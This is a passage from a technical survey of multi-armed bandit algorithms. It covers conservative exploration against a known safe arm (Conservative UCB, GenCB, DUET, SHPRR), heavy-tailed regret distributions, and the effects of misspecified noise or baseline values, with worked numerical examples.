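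Lattimore's lower bound does not apply here because a player who follows the mixture still explores, trying each arm about δT times in T rounds, and these trials add no regret relative to the mixture. To keep constant regret to a single arm, a player must play that arm almost all the time and so learns hardly anything about the others.

The number of trials also explains why δ has to appear in the bound. With δT plays of an arm, the player can detect an advantage of about 1/√(δT), and missing an advantage of that size for T rounds adds about √(T/δ) to the regret. Müller and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for a mixture of two arms with probabilities 1 − δ and δ. The first arm always has loss 1/2, and the second is slightly better or slightly worse. If the second arm is worse, a player with constant regret to the mixture can choose it only slightly more than δT times, which is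 too few plays to recognise the case where it is better.

For arms with fixed means, a second algorithm matches this order up to logarithmic factors. The player starts with the given mixture and changes it only if the new mixture would be better under all means consistent with the data. With high probability, the expected reward per round therefore never falls.

The constants are again large. In the five-arm example, choosing uniformly among the arms averages 0.46, so the best arm beats this baseline by 0.14. With δ = 0.2, R, which sets the phase lengths, is about 9√T. The regret bound of roughly 2R per phase falls below 0.14 · T only after millions of rounds.

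In simulations, the algorithm began to outperform its baseline much sooner. Müller and colleagues ran an extended version of it for 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and repeated each experiment five times. The baseline was the equilibrium strategy, which cannot lose on average, and the player considered only the actions that strategy uses. An ordinary learning algorithm lost money to both the equilibrium strategy and the new algorithm. Against an opponent who bluffed whenever holding a Jack, the equilibrium strategy won nothing. The new algorithm did about as well at first, then began to win almost as fast as possible, without the ordinary learner's initial losses.

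Adding a little randomness does not give this protection to a player whose baseline is a single safe arm. In the five-arm example, playing each of the four risky arms with probability δ lowers the average reward by 0.2 · δ per round. To keep the total loss below B, δ must be at most 5B/T. The term √(T/δ) is then at least T/√(5B), so the bound on regret to the best arm is again linear in T.

### Routes, product lists and an unknown horizon

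Hu and colleagues extend the method to choices that combine several arms, such as a route made up of several roads or a page that recommends several products. The player observes the loss on every arm in the chosen combination. Their algorithm, DUET, requires a baseline that includes each arm with a probability of at least δ, but the baseline need not use every combination. With three arms, for example, a baseline that randomly picks either arms 1 and 2 or arms 2 and 3 includes every arm, although it never combines arms 1 and 3.

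Müller and colleagues calculate R from the horizon before the first round. DUET replaces it with a budget for the learner's estimated regret, which starts low and grows when necessary. After each round the player makes two checks:

- If the learner's estimated regret in the current phase exceeds the budget, the player doubles the budget and restarts the learner with a small share.
- Otherwise, if the baseline is behind the best fixed combination by more than four times the budget, the player restarts the learner with twice its previous share.

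The learner's share increases only after a phase with an estimated gain over the baseline, and that gain offsets the greater risk in the next phase. For each value of the budget, the loss to the baseline is at most 2L, where L is the largest possible loss in a single round. The number of budget increases grows only with the logarithm of T, and so does the total loss. With five ordinary arms, one chosen per round, and δ = 0.2, the bound is 40 units after 10,000 rounds and 54 after a million. This is more than the single unit in Müller and colleagues' theorem, but the player does not need to know the horizon.

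If an opponent chooses the losses, the regret to the best combination is of order √(T/δ) · (ln T)³. If the losses come from fixed distributions and one combination is best by a gap of Δ, the regret is of order (ln T)⁴/(δΔ). The player need not know which case applies. Hu and colleagues do not specify the constants in these bounds, and the logarithmic factors are large. The factor that appears as (ln T)³ in the first bound is 8,000 in the example with 10,000 rounds. The loss bound applies to the expected loss at each fixed horizon, so the player may fall further behind the baseline in a single run.

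## 2016 to 2026: staying close to the known arm's income in every round

A cap on the expected loss at the end of the game does not control when the loss occurs. With 10,000 rounds, a safe arm worth 0.5 units a round and a cap of 500 units, a player could earn nothing for the first thousand rounds and still stay within the cap. A company that pays its bills from daily sales might be bankrupt by then. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional firm that wants to test new website content but can't afford to be more than 10 per cent below its usual revenue at any point.

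They therefore require that after every round t

(sum of the means of the arms played so far) ≥ (1 − α) · μ0 · t,

where α is the share of the safe arm's income that the player may put at risk. The permitted shortfall, αμ0t, grows with time. With μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it is 0.05 after one round, 5 after a hundred and 500 after 10,000. If someone checked the total only at the end of those 10,000 rounds, the player could use the same 500 units at any time.

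### Saving before exploring

The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is the player's budget, which must never be negative. In the example each round requires 0.45, so a safe play adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested arm may have a mean of zero, in which case trying it lowers the budget by 0.45. The player must therefore make nine safe plays before the first trial. In general the player needs (1 − α)/α safe plays, whatever μ0 is, so α = 0.01 requires 99.

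A naive method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, does all the saving at the start. The player chooses an ordinary bandit algorithm with a known regret bound R for the whole game, but first plays the safe arm for R/(αμ0) rounds. The savings then cover anything the algorithm could lose, so it can run without restriction. If R is 200 units over 10,000 rounds, the saving takes 4,000 rounds. With an advantage of 0.1, those rounds add 400 units of regret, which is twice R. A longer game requires more saving, because R grows with √T.

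The method is much better if the player knows the advantage g as well as μ0. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that saving first then achieves the best possible order of worst-case regret. The reason is that a learning player soon begins to earn more than the constraint requires. Suppose that the algorithm's regret over any m rounds is at most C√m. After N safe plays and m rounds of learning, the budget is at least

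αμ0 · N + (g + αμ0) · m − C√m.

The last two terms together are never below −C²/(4(g + αμ0)), so it is enough to make

N = C²/(4αμ0 · (g + αμ0))

safe plays, however long the game lasts. In the five-arm example, with the loss-based version of Exp3 choosing among the four risky arms, this comes to about 760 plays. The guaranteed gain over the safe arm then begins at about 3,000 rounds. However, this calculation ensures only that the player meets the constraint on average over many games, and few players know g.

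### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, does not need g. It alternates between saving and exploring, and each round has four steps.

1. For each risky arm with n plays, the player calculates a high and a low estimate of its mean by adding √(L/n) to its average and subtracting the same amount. L grows slowly with n, and a larger L makes it less likely that a true mean lies outside its two estimates. The low estimate is never set below zero. For the safe arm, both estimates equal μ0.
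2. The arm with the highest high estimate becomes the candidate, much as in UCB1.
3. The player works out a cautious figure for the budget, using the low estimate of each arm in place of its mean and assuming that the candidate is played next.
4. If this figure is at least zero, the player chooses the candidate. Otherwise the player chooses the safe arm, which adds αμ0 to the budget.

The player recalculates the low estimates in every round, so past plays of a good arm gain value as the evidence for it accumulates.

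The low estimates are zero at first. Wu and colleagues give two formulas for L, and the tighter one, adjusted to rewards between 0 and 1, gives about 4 for 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. An arm with an average of 0.6 then has a low estimate of zero until its twelfth play. Until then, every trial counts as a loss of 0.45, even if it succeeds, and the player has to make up for it with nine plays of the known arm. The player therefore explores in one round out of ten, like a company that shows a new page to 10 per cent of its visitors. The share of exploration rises once the low estimates are above zero.

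### How much later the player gets ahead

In the five-arm example, the player still gets ahead of the known arm once the good arm has more plays than the three bad arms together, and the constraint doesn't change how many trials that takes. Conservative UCB estimates each arm only from that arm's own record, so it tries the risky arms in the same order as it would without the constraint, but later. Nine safe plays build up enough surplus for any trial, so reaching a given number of trials takes at most ten times as long, or 1/α times in general.

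If the arms' indices stay roughly equal, as in the earlier estimate for UCB1, the player needs about 110 trials to get ahead. Without the constraint, these would be the first 110 rounds. UCB1 needs around 400 because its bonus is larger and it also tests the safe arm. With the constraint, the player also makes about 640 safe plays before getting ahead at around round 750. Over the whole game, the player makes about 840 safe plays, the last at around round 1,100, and they add 84 units to the regret.

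Nearly all of these safe plays protect against arms that are not in the example. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares Conservative UCB with an imaginary version that knows the true budget. In the five-arm example, a trial of a bad arm actually loses only 0.05 compared with the known arm, and a trial of the good arm gains 0.15, so that version would need at most a handful of safe plays.

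The protection matters when the risky arms are much worse. If the three bad arms had means of 0.1 instead of 0.4, an unconstrained player would be 11 units behind the safe arm after trying each of the four risky arms ten times. The constraint permits a shortfall of only 2 units after 40 rounds, and Conservative UCB would have tried risky arms only four times by then.

### The cost in the regret bound

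With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round. Its regret bound is the usual logarithmic one plus

(g/(αμ0)) · (2K + 6L · Σ 1/max{Δ_i, g − Δ_i}),

where the sum runs over the risky arms and L takes its value at the horizon. In the worst case the added cost is of order KL/(αμ0). With δ = 1/T, L is of order ln T, so the added cost grows far more slowly than √T.

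The proof starts from the last round in which the player chose the safe arm. The cautious budget figure was negative at that point, so the player's total savings were smaller than the apparent losses from the risky arms. For an arm with n plays, the uncertainty about its total reward is √(Ln). If its mean exceeds the required level by b, the arm also earns a surplus of b · n, so its apparent loss, √(Ln) − b · n, is at most L/(4b). A bad arm has no such surplus, but the player stops choosing it after about 4L/Δ_i² plays. Each arm's apparent loss is therefore at most of order L, and so is the number of safe plays.

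In the five-arm example, this bound first guarantees a gain over the safe arm at about 17,100 rounds, compared with 2,500 for the same algorithm without the constraint. Both figures are far above the estimates of 750 and 110, but the ratio is almost the same, at nearly seven. The constraint adds less regret if the safe arm is close to the best and the other arms are clearly worse, because the player then rejects those arms quickly and loses little while saving.

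No algorithm can avoid a cost of this kind. Wu and colleagues show that, for m risky arms and a long enough game, any algorithm that meets the constraint for all means has a regret of at least

max{m/(51.5 · αμ0), √(mT)/7.2}

for some set of means. The first term matches the added cost of Conservative UCB except for the logarithm and a constant. To prove it, they make every risky arm slightly worse than the safe arm, by an amount so small that testing all the arms would use up the whole allowance of αμ0T. With four risky arms and 10,000 rounds, the first term is the larger one only if α is below about 0.6 per cent. At α = 0.001 it raises the minimum from 28 units to 155.

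The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so checking the total only once, at the end, would not improve the worst case. This agrees with Lattimore's frontier. If the permitted loss to the safe arm is αμ0T, the regret to some other arm must be of order KT/(αμ0T) = K/(αμ0), which does not depend on T.

### Simulations on the five-arm example

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on five arms with the same means as in the example, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point on their curves. In the first experiment, they kept the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB did worse relative to ordinary UCB as α approached zero. At zero, the player can never leave the safe arm and loses 0.1 per round. BudgetFirst had to build up its budget for a long time even under mild constraints. In the second experiment, they set α to 0.1 and varied the horizon up to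 100,000 rounds. Conservative UCB's regret per round was eventually almost as low as UCB's.

Unbalanced MOSS also had low regret, but it violated the constraint in early rounds. Its targets limit the loss only at the end of the game, so it is free to explore from the first round, which gives it a considerable advantage. For 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the paper's formulas give a target of 143 units for the safe arm and 280 for each risky arm. The same lower bound applies to both kinds of constraint, but in these simulations, enforcing the constraint in every round led to noticeably more regret than enforcing it only at the end.

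A player who doesn't know μ0 can estimate it as they do the other means. While the safe arm accounts for less than a fraction 1 − α of plays, a higher μ0 would shrink the budget, so the player uses the high estimate. In the regret bound, the constant 6 becomes 7 and the safe arm adds a logarithmic term. Not knowing μ0 also made only a small difference in the simulations.

When arms share unknown features, estimating the candidate and the baseline separately is wasteful because an error that affects both counts twice. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by directly bounding the difference between the two. In Cheng's experiments, the player fell back on the baseline much less often with this bound.

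The constraint adds more regret if an opponent chooses the risky arms' rewards. Wu and colleagues let the player run any suitable algorithm while the income so far would satisfy the constraint even if the next reward were zero. The added regret in their bound contains 1/(αμ0)², which is 400 in the example, compared with 20 for 1/(αμ0). They left open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could remove the square.

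### Counting the rewards actually received

For arms with fixed means, the constraint applies to those means, not to the rewards actually received. A referee objected in the ICML reviews of *Conservative Bandits* that a manager who needs a certain amount of cash needs a constraint on the money that comes in.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) studies that version. Its method, GenCB, works with any standard bandit algorithm. The player adds up all past rewards and follows the algorithm whenever a reward of zero in this round would still leave the total at or above (1 − α)μ0t. Otherwise the player chooses the safe arm, so the constraint is met with certainty, not just with high probability.

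This method also credits a success much sooner. In the example, the player again starts with nine safe plays. If the first trial succeeds, the budget rises from 0.45 to 1, which is enough for two more trials even if both fail. Conservative UCB would require nine more safe plays before each of those trials. Du and colleagues prove that the expected number of safe plays stays below a limit that does not depend on T. In simulations with between 24 and 144 risky arms, their method chose the safe arm less often than Conservative UCB and had clearly lower regret.

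The certainty depends on the safe arm paying steadily. Du and colleagues assume that it pays exactly μ0 every time, or at least never less than a known positive amount. If the safe arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, it may pay nothing for several rounds in a row, so no player can guarantee a minimum income.

### Choices that depend on the customer

An online shop knows something about each visitor, so the best page may differ between visitors. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes every option by a list of d features and assumes that the option's mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The player keeps a set of all weights consistent with the data, and may choose a new option only if the running total would satisfy the constraint under the least favourable weights in that set.

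With high probability, the number of rounds spent on the baseline stays below a bound that does not grow with the horizon, whereas the corresponding bound for Conservative UCB grows logarithmically. Part of this difference comes from the choice of δ. The first bound contains ln(1/δ), and Du and colleagues point out that the usual choice of δ = 1/T turns this into ln T. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the approach to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

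A stricter constraint applies to each round separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) requires every action to have a mean reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's, so the player cannot use reward from earlier rounds to offset a risky trial. With separate arms, this would rule out choosing an untested arm with certainty. The player could at most try it with probability α and play the safe arm otherwise, which keeps the expected reward at or above the required level.

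Lin and Moothedath do something similar with features. In the first phase, the player moves from the baseline action in a random direction, by a distance small enough to keep the action within the constraint. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses the same kind of step for a network of cooperating players. Lin and Moothedath's player also works on many related tasks at once. If the tasks depend on a few shared features, data from one task help with the others, and the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of tasks instead of in proportion to it.

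### When the player sees only preferences

The player usually learns nothing from playing the safe arm, so each round usually goes to either saving or learning. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) found a setting where the player can do both at once. In each round the player shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item. The player must keep the running total of the better item's score in each pair above 1 − α times the baseline's total.

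Because only the better item in a pair counts, the player can show the baseline item next to any other item without risk. The player chooses the partner expected to give the most information, since showing the baseline twice would satisfy the constraint but reveal nothing. The number of these fallback rounds again has a limit that does not depend on the horizon.

The researchers ran simulations of 10,000 rounds with 50 items and α = 0.05, averaging over 50 repetitions. An algorithm without the constraint fell to 84 per cent of the baseline's total score and stayed below the required 95 per cent for roughly the first hundred rounds. The conservative version never fell below 99 per cent. Its regret was 1.39 times as high as the unconstrained algorithm's, but less than a third of the regret from always choosing the baseline. They had tuned both algorithms beyond what their theorems cover, so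 the proofs do not guarantee these results.

### A loss limit for finding the best arm

SHPRR, Nouli and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best arm without ever playing the baseline, also applies its loss limit in every round. The limit is a fixed amount B, measured in rewards actually received.

In each phase of the search, the player samples the remaining arms in turn and then drops the half with the lower averages, until one arm is left. Each phase gets a share of B proportional to n^a, where n is the number of arms still in the search and a is between 0 and 1. A phase ends when less than one unit of its share remains, so a single bad reward cannot break the limit. Anything left over passes to the next phase.

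For the four risky arms of the example, with B = 30 and a = 1, the first phase gets 20 units and the second gets 10. At an average loss of 0.05 per play, the first phase lasts about 380 plays unless a separate limit on plays ends it sooner. With equal shares of 15 units, it would last about 280. A player who then adopts the good arm, with its advantage of 0.1, recovers even a full 30-unit loss in about 300 further plays on average.

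Nouli and colleagues compared SHPRR with three other methods, using 500 runs for each setting. In an artificial setting called Trap, SHPRR with a = 0.9 found the best arm in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for a similar method that gives every phase an equal share. But where one arm stood out and the rest were equally bad, SHPRR succeeded in about 90 per cent of runs and one competitor in 99.8 per cent. On votes from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, with several thousand captions as arms, a = 0.5 worked best in two of three contests, and giving still more of the budget to the early phases reduced the success rate.

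## 2009 to 2026: unlucky runs and wrong assumptions

SHPRR limits the loss in the rewards a player actually receives in a single game, whereas most bandit guarantees limit the average loss over many imagined repetitions of it.

### One run instead of an average

Three quantities describe how far a player falls short of the best arm:

- The expected regret R_T is an average over all possible runs.
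- The regret in means of a single run is Σ Δ_i · N_i, where N_i counts how often the player chose arm i in that run. Most papers call it pseudo-regret, and its average is R_T.
- The realised regret is T · μ_best minus the rewards the player received.

The last two differ by the noise, which is the total reward received minus the total of the means of the arms played. If the safe arm pays exactly μ0 in every round, then

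realised surplus = T · g − (regret in means) + noise.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, bound the noise for every algorithm. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability of losing x units or more to noise is at most exp(−2x²/T). Over 10,000 rounds, the player can therefore be 95 per cent sure of losing less than about 122 units to noise. Simchi-Levi and colleagues then set the noise aside because even a player who always chose the best arm could not avoid it, but a player who wants to be ahead in money has to include it.

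Suppose the player knows from the start that the 0.6 arm is best, so that the regret in means is zero. With rewards of 1 or 0, the total after T rounds has mean 0.6T and standard deviation √(0.24T). The player is 95 per cent sure of earning more than 0.5 per round once 0.1T exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 65 rounds. With an arm of 0.51 it takes about 6,760. This wait also grows as 1/g², because the advantage adds up in proportion to T and the noise only as √T. (A player who moved to the safe arm as soon as they were ahead could be 95 per cent sure of a lead after 21 rounds, but the lead would be half a unit.)

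A stricter comparison uses the arm that ends up with the highest total reward, as in the analysis of Exp3. Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, shows that this changes little if one arm is clearly best. But with two identical arms, regret measured by the arms' means is zero, while the expected shortfall against the luckier arm is of order √T. If each arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, that shortfall is about 28 units after 10,000 rounds.

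### An unlucky start

Luck also affects which arms the player chooses, and this can lose the player much more reward than the noise does. In 2009 Audibert, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári found that the regret of UCB1 and similar algorithms can far exceed its logarithmic average, and that the probability of this falls only as a power of T.

A simple example is KL-UCB choosing between a safe arm that returns 0.5 and a risky arm that returns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the first n plays of the risky arm all fail, its index after t rounds is 1 − t^(−1/n), which stays at or below 0.5 through round 2^n. The first ten plays all fail in about one game in 9,500. The player then spends nearly all of the first 1,024 rounds on the safe arm and loses about 100 units. Each further failure multiplies the probability by 0.4 but doubles the loss, so the probability of losing more than x units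 falls roughly as x^(−1.32).

A player who knows the horizon can put ln T in the index from the first round. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that player gives up only after fourteen failures in a row, which happens about once in 370,000 games. *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) proves a general version of this difference. An algorithm that knows the horizon can keep regret of order ln T with probability at least 1 − 1/T, which no anytime algorithm can do in general.

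Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, show that the problem affects every algorithm that exactly attains the Lai–Robbins limit. For normal rewards with known variance, and for most other continuous families, any such algorithm satisfies

P(regret in means > x) ≈ 1/x

for all x between a small power of T and a fixed share of T. The approximation means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1. For rewards of 1 or 0, the tail is lighter. Under KL-UCB it falls as x^(−s), where s is ln(1 − μ_best)/ln(1 − μ_second) and μ_second is the second-highest mean. The exponent s is 1.32 for means of 0.6 and 0.5, as in the example, but only 1.03 for 0.51 and 0.50.

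The proof reverses the Lai–Robbins argument. If the best arm had some low mean z, the player would drop it after about (ln T)/KL(z, μ_second) plays. After n plays, the real arm can have an average as low as z with probability exp(−n · KL(z, μ_best)). Substituting the first expression for n gives a probability of about T^(−KL(z, μ_best)/KL(z, μ_second)) that the player wrongly drops the best arm. For normal rewards, the ratio in the exponent approaches 1 as z falls, because a bad enough streak is almost equally unlikely under both means.

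A 1/x tail is also the heaviest that logarithmic regret allows, since summing 1/x from 1 to T gives roughly ln T. But rare bad runs dominate the spread. The mean squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T, so the standard deviation is at least of order √T, although the mean is of order ln T. Typical runs vary much less. For two arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and a gap of 0.1 between their means, the limit formulas that Fan and Glynn quote give a regret of about 184 units after 10,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of 86.

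*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the upper bounds on the regret tail to much broader classes of rewards, including all distributions on a bounded range. Its algorithm is a form of KL-UCB that does not assume a particular family of reward distributions. For rewards with finitely many possible values, the upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly. The paper also gives an extreme case in which the best arm always gives a reward of 1. That arm cannot have an unlucky streak, so the argument for a heavy tail does not apply.

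### Missing a gain or making a loss

A run can have large regret without falling behind the safe arm. Fan and Glynn prove that runs with very large regret almost always come from underestimating the best arm. Overestimating an inferior arm for most of the game would require unusually high rewards from it over a number of plays proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

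In the five-arm example, the safe arm is the second-best arm, so an unlucky player most likely settles on it, missing the gain of 0.1 per round but not continuing to lose against the safe arm. To keep losing, the player would have to settle on a bad arm. If the player treats the safe arm as unknown, this requires unlucky streaks on both better arms, and the exponent s rises from 1.32 to about 3.15 (ignoring the tie between the bad arms). If the player uses μ0 as the safe arm's index, the player cannot underestimate that arm. A bad arm would then have to keep looking better than 0.5 by luck alone, which soon becomes extremely improbable. Knowing μ0 therefore protects the player against the worst losses, but not against missing the better arm.

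The greedy rules of Zhou and colleagues carry a larger risk of this kind, because their probability of settling on a wrong arm does not shrink as the horizon grows.

### When the noise model is wrong

The 1/x tail leaves no margin for underestimating the variance. Fan and Glynn show that if a player runs KL-UCB for normal rewards of variance v but the true variance is V, the tail falls as x^(−v/V). If V is larger than v, expected regret grows at least roughly as T^(1 − v/V). Underestimating the variance by a third (V = 1.5v) is enough to turn logarithmic regret into regret of order T^(1/3) or more. If V is 4v, the power is at least 3/4. The regret can still be sublinear, so the player may eventually get ahead, but the earlier bound on how long that takes no longer holds. The same result applies to Thompson sampling with normal rewards.

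Fan and Glynn checked this in simulations with means of 0.1 and 0, an assumed variance of 1 and true variances from 1 to 4. They recorded the share of runs in which the player chose the worse arm in at least 80 per cent of rounds, and these shares approached the predicted powers of T. Ignoring constants, a true variance four times the assumed one raises the chance of such a run over 10,000 rounds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

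Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4, so an algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake. It is still unsafe if an arm's expected reward depends on its earlier rewards, because UCB1's guarantee assumes no such dependence. Fan and Glynn give an example with rewards of 1 or 0, where the best arm succeeds in 80 per cent of plays overall, but in 87.5 per cent after a success and 50 per cent after a failure. If the second arm has a mean reward of 0.7, the exponent under KL-UCB falls from 1.34 for independent rewards to 0.58, because failures come in clusters and a long bad start is much more likely. Expected regret then grows at least as about T^0.42, even though the player has the right distribution for each single reward.

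### Wider confidence bounds

The obvious remedy is to explore more, so Fan and Glynn multiply the threshold in KL-UCB's index by 1 + b, for some positive b. The tail then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), and expected regret becomes 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins limit. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this lighter tail on every problem with lower expected regret. In simulations over 7,000 rounds, b = 0.75 gave a tail exponent of about 1.75, as predicted.

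For normal rewards, the wider bounds keep regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance. In *Bandit algorithms: Letting go of logarithmic regret for statistical robustness*, Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020) show that no algorithm with logarithmic regret can cover all noise levels. They give algorithms that need no noise parameter and whose regret grows only slightly faster than ln T.

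UCB1 compares better on the risk of large losses than on average regret. Its bonus is the one KL-UCB would use for normal rewards of variance 1, which is at least four times the variance of any reward between 0 and 1. This larger bonus accounts for part of UCB1's higher average regret, but it also makes large losses rarer. For a risky arm of 0.6 and a safe arm of 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula gives an exponent of about 6.9 for UCB1, compared with 1.32 for KL-UCB. A loss ten times as large is therefore about seven million times rarer under UCB1, but only about 21 times rarer under KL-UCB.

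Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, set a stricter requirement, that the probability of linear regret fall exponentially in some power of T. They prove that no algorithm with logarithmic regret can meet it, but that algorithms with worst-case regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, can. Their 2023 paper gives the whole trade-off. Suppose worst-case regret is of order T^p and regret for fixed means is of order T^q, with p at least 1/2 and q between 0 and p. For x well above the expected order, the smallest achievable probability of regret above x is then exp(−E), where E, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is as follows.

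| | Horizon known | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst set of means | smaller of x/T^(1−p) and T^q | smaller of x/T^(1−p) and x^q |
| Fixed means | T^q | x^q |

When q = 0, the usual logarithmic case, E grows no faster than a power of ln T and the tail stays heavy. When p = q = 1/2 and the loss is proportional to T, E is of order √T.

An algorithm that keeps regret low when an arm is bad can more easily miss that arm when it is good, as in Lattimore and Munos's trade-off for the advertising company. If its expected regret when the arm is bad is R', its probability of a large regret when the arm is good is at least exp(−C · R'), where C does not depend on T.

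Their algorithm for a known horizon plays all remaining arms in turn. It drops an arm when the arm's average plus a bonus is below another arm's average minus its bonus. In the simplest version the bonus is

η · √((T/K) · ln T)/n

after n plays, where η is a tuning constant. With five arms, 10,000 rounds and η = 1, this is 1.36 after 100 plays, compared with 0.43 for UCB1, so the player cannot drop any arm that early. After 2,000 plays it is 0.07, compared with 0.10. The player explores more at the start, when a mistake would last longest, and less towards the end.

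The drawback is that regret for fixed means is of order √T instead of ln T. This matters little to a player who mainly wants to beat a known arm, because break-even usually comes before regret would slow to its logarithmic rate.

### A break-even horizon at 95 per cent

A high-probability bound limits the regret, measured by the arms' means, on all but a small share δ of runs. The usual bound for UCB is of order √(KT · ln(T/δ)), and the player has to choose δ in advance because the exploration bonus depends on it.

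For the five-arm example, let the bonus be √(ln(KT/δ)/(2n)). By the same argument as for UCB1, with probability at least 1 − δ the player stops choosing an inferior arm once twice its bonus is smaller than the gap, which gives

regret in means ≤ 2 · ln(KT/δ) · Σ 1/Δ_i + Σ Δ_i.

With δ = 0.05 the bound is 50 · ln(100T) + 0.7, which falls below 0.1T at about 6,720 rounds. To be ahead in rewards actually received, the player must also allow for noise. Splitting the 5 per cent equally between the two sources of error adds 1.36√T to the bound and raises the horizon to about 8,420 rounds.

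| 95 per cent certainty that | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| a player who knows the best arm has earned more than a fixed μ0 per round | 65 | 6,760 |
| the same player has earned more than someone on a safe arm that pays 1 or 0 | 140 | 13,600 |
| the learning player is ahead in means | 6,720 | 917,000 |
| the learning player has earned more than a fixed μ0 per round | 8,420 | 1.10 million |

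The horizon of 8,420 rounds is shorter than the 19,800 that UCB1's bound gives for average regret, because the player accepts a 5 per cent risk of failure and can therefore use a much smaller bonus. In runs that fail, the bound allows any loss up to 0.2 per round for the whole game. Lowering the risk to one in a million roughly doubles the horizon, to about 16,400 rounds, but the player has to choose the risk before the first round.

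Lattimore and Szepesvári asked whether a single algorithm could keep regret below a constant times √(KT) · ln(1/δ) for every δ at once. Simchi-Levi and colleagues came close in 2022, with √(KT) · ln(T/δ)/√(ln T). Exp3-IX, a variant of Exp3, has a similar guarantee against an opponent, with ln(K/δ)/√(ln K) in place of the logarithmic terms, but only for rewards within a known range. Covering every δ with one algorithm makes the constants larger. Even with the best choice of η, the explicit bound in the 2023 paper guarantees a lead in means with 95 per cent certainty only after about 250,000 rounds in the five-arm example.

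### A misjudged safe arm

All of this assumes the player has the right value for μ0. Suppose they instead use a wrong value m and compare it with an optimistic estimate of one risky arm, as in the rule whose regret never exceeds 0.33/Δ when the risky arm is better.

If m is too high, the player may miss a better arm. When the true μ0 is 0.5 and the risky arm's mean is 0.6, assuming 0.55 does little harm. The risky arm's apparent advantage halves, and the bound on regret rises from 3.2 to about 13 units. Assuming 0.65 makes the risky arm look worse than the safe one, and in a game of 10,000 rounds the player largely abandons it after about 3,700 plays. They then forgo 0.1 per round but do not fall behind the safe arm.

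Underestimating the known arm's mean, μ0, is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose μ0 is 0.5 but the player assumes 0.4, and the risky arm has mean 0.45. The player settles on the risky arm and permanently loses 0.05 per round. The risky arm's rewards don't reveal the mistake, because its mean really is above 0.4. The loss per round can be as large as the error in μ0.

The player therefore needs a more precise estimate of μ0 when the advantage g they hope to find is smaller. If past rewards are 0 or 1 with a mean near 1/2, the average of n of them has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.98/√n. Keeping this margin to half the advantage takes about 384 past rewards for g = 0.1 and 38,400 for g = 0.01. The estimate can also be biased. If a company chose its current page because it did best in an earlier test, the results of that test probably overstate the page's true mean. With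 five equally good pages, each shown to 1,000 visitors who buy with probability 1/2, the winner's observed rate is on average 0.018 above its true mean, which is larger than an advantage of 0.01.

An error in μ0 also shifts the minimum income that Conservative UCB requires. With α = 0.1 and a true mean of 0.5, a player who assumes 0.45 may fall 19 per cent below the safe arm's income without noticing a violation. If the player assumes more than 0.556, the minimum exceeds the safe arm's average income.

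A correct value of μ0 can also go out of date. In one model from Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2023), every reward includes a level that changes from round to round but is the same for all arms, as when a recession reduces sales on every version of a web page. The gaps between arms and the definition of regret stay the same, but a remembered μ0 becomes misleading. If the level falls by 0.15, the good arm drops from 0.6 to 0.45 and looks worse than the remembered 0.5, although the safe arm now averages only 0.35.

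Their solution is to compare arms only with one another. The player repeatedly goes through all remaining arms, in a new random order each time, and drops those that fall clearly behind. With a fixed order, a shared reward level that alternated between high and low could favour the same arm every time. In the resulting bound, a level that moves within a range B adds B/2 to the noise parameter σ, which is 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. With B = 1/2, the exponents in the tail bound shrink by a factor of 2.25. The method requires a known horizon, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues leave an anytime version open.

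Such comparisons require the player to keep playing the safe arm, and the player can no longer rely on its known mean. If a better arm is available, a player who plays the safe arm in one round out of twenty loses 5 per cent of the possible gain. After 10,000 rounds, that player knows the safe arm's average over that period to within about 0.044.

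## 1999 to 2026: changing rewards and other players

When the rewards of all arms rise and fall by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same. Often, however, each arm changes in its own way, so neither the gaps nor the advantage g is fixed. The guarantees for UCB1 and Thompson sampling then no longer hold, but those for Exp3 and related algorithms do.

### The best single arm in hindsight

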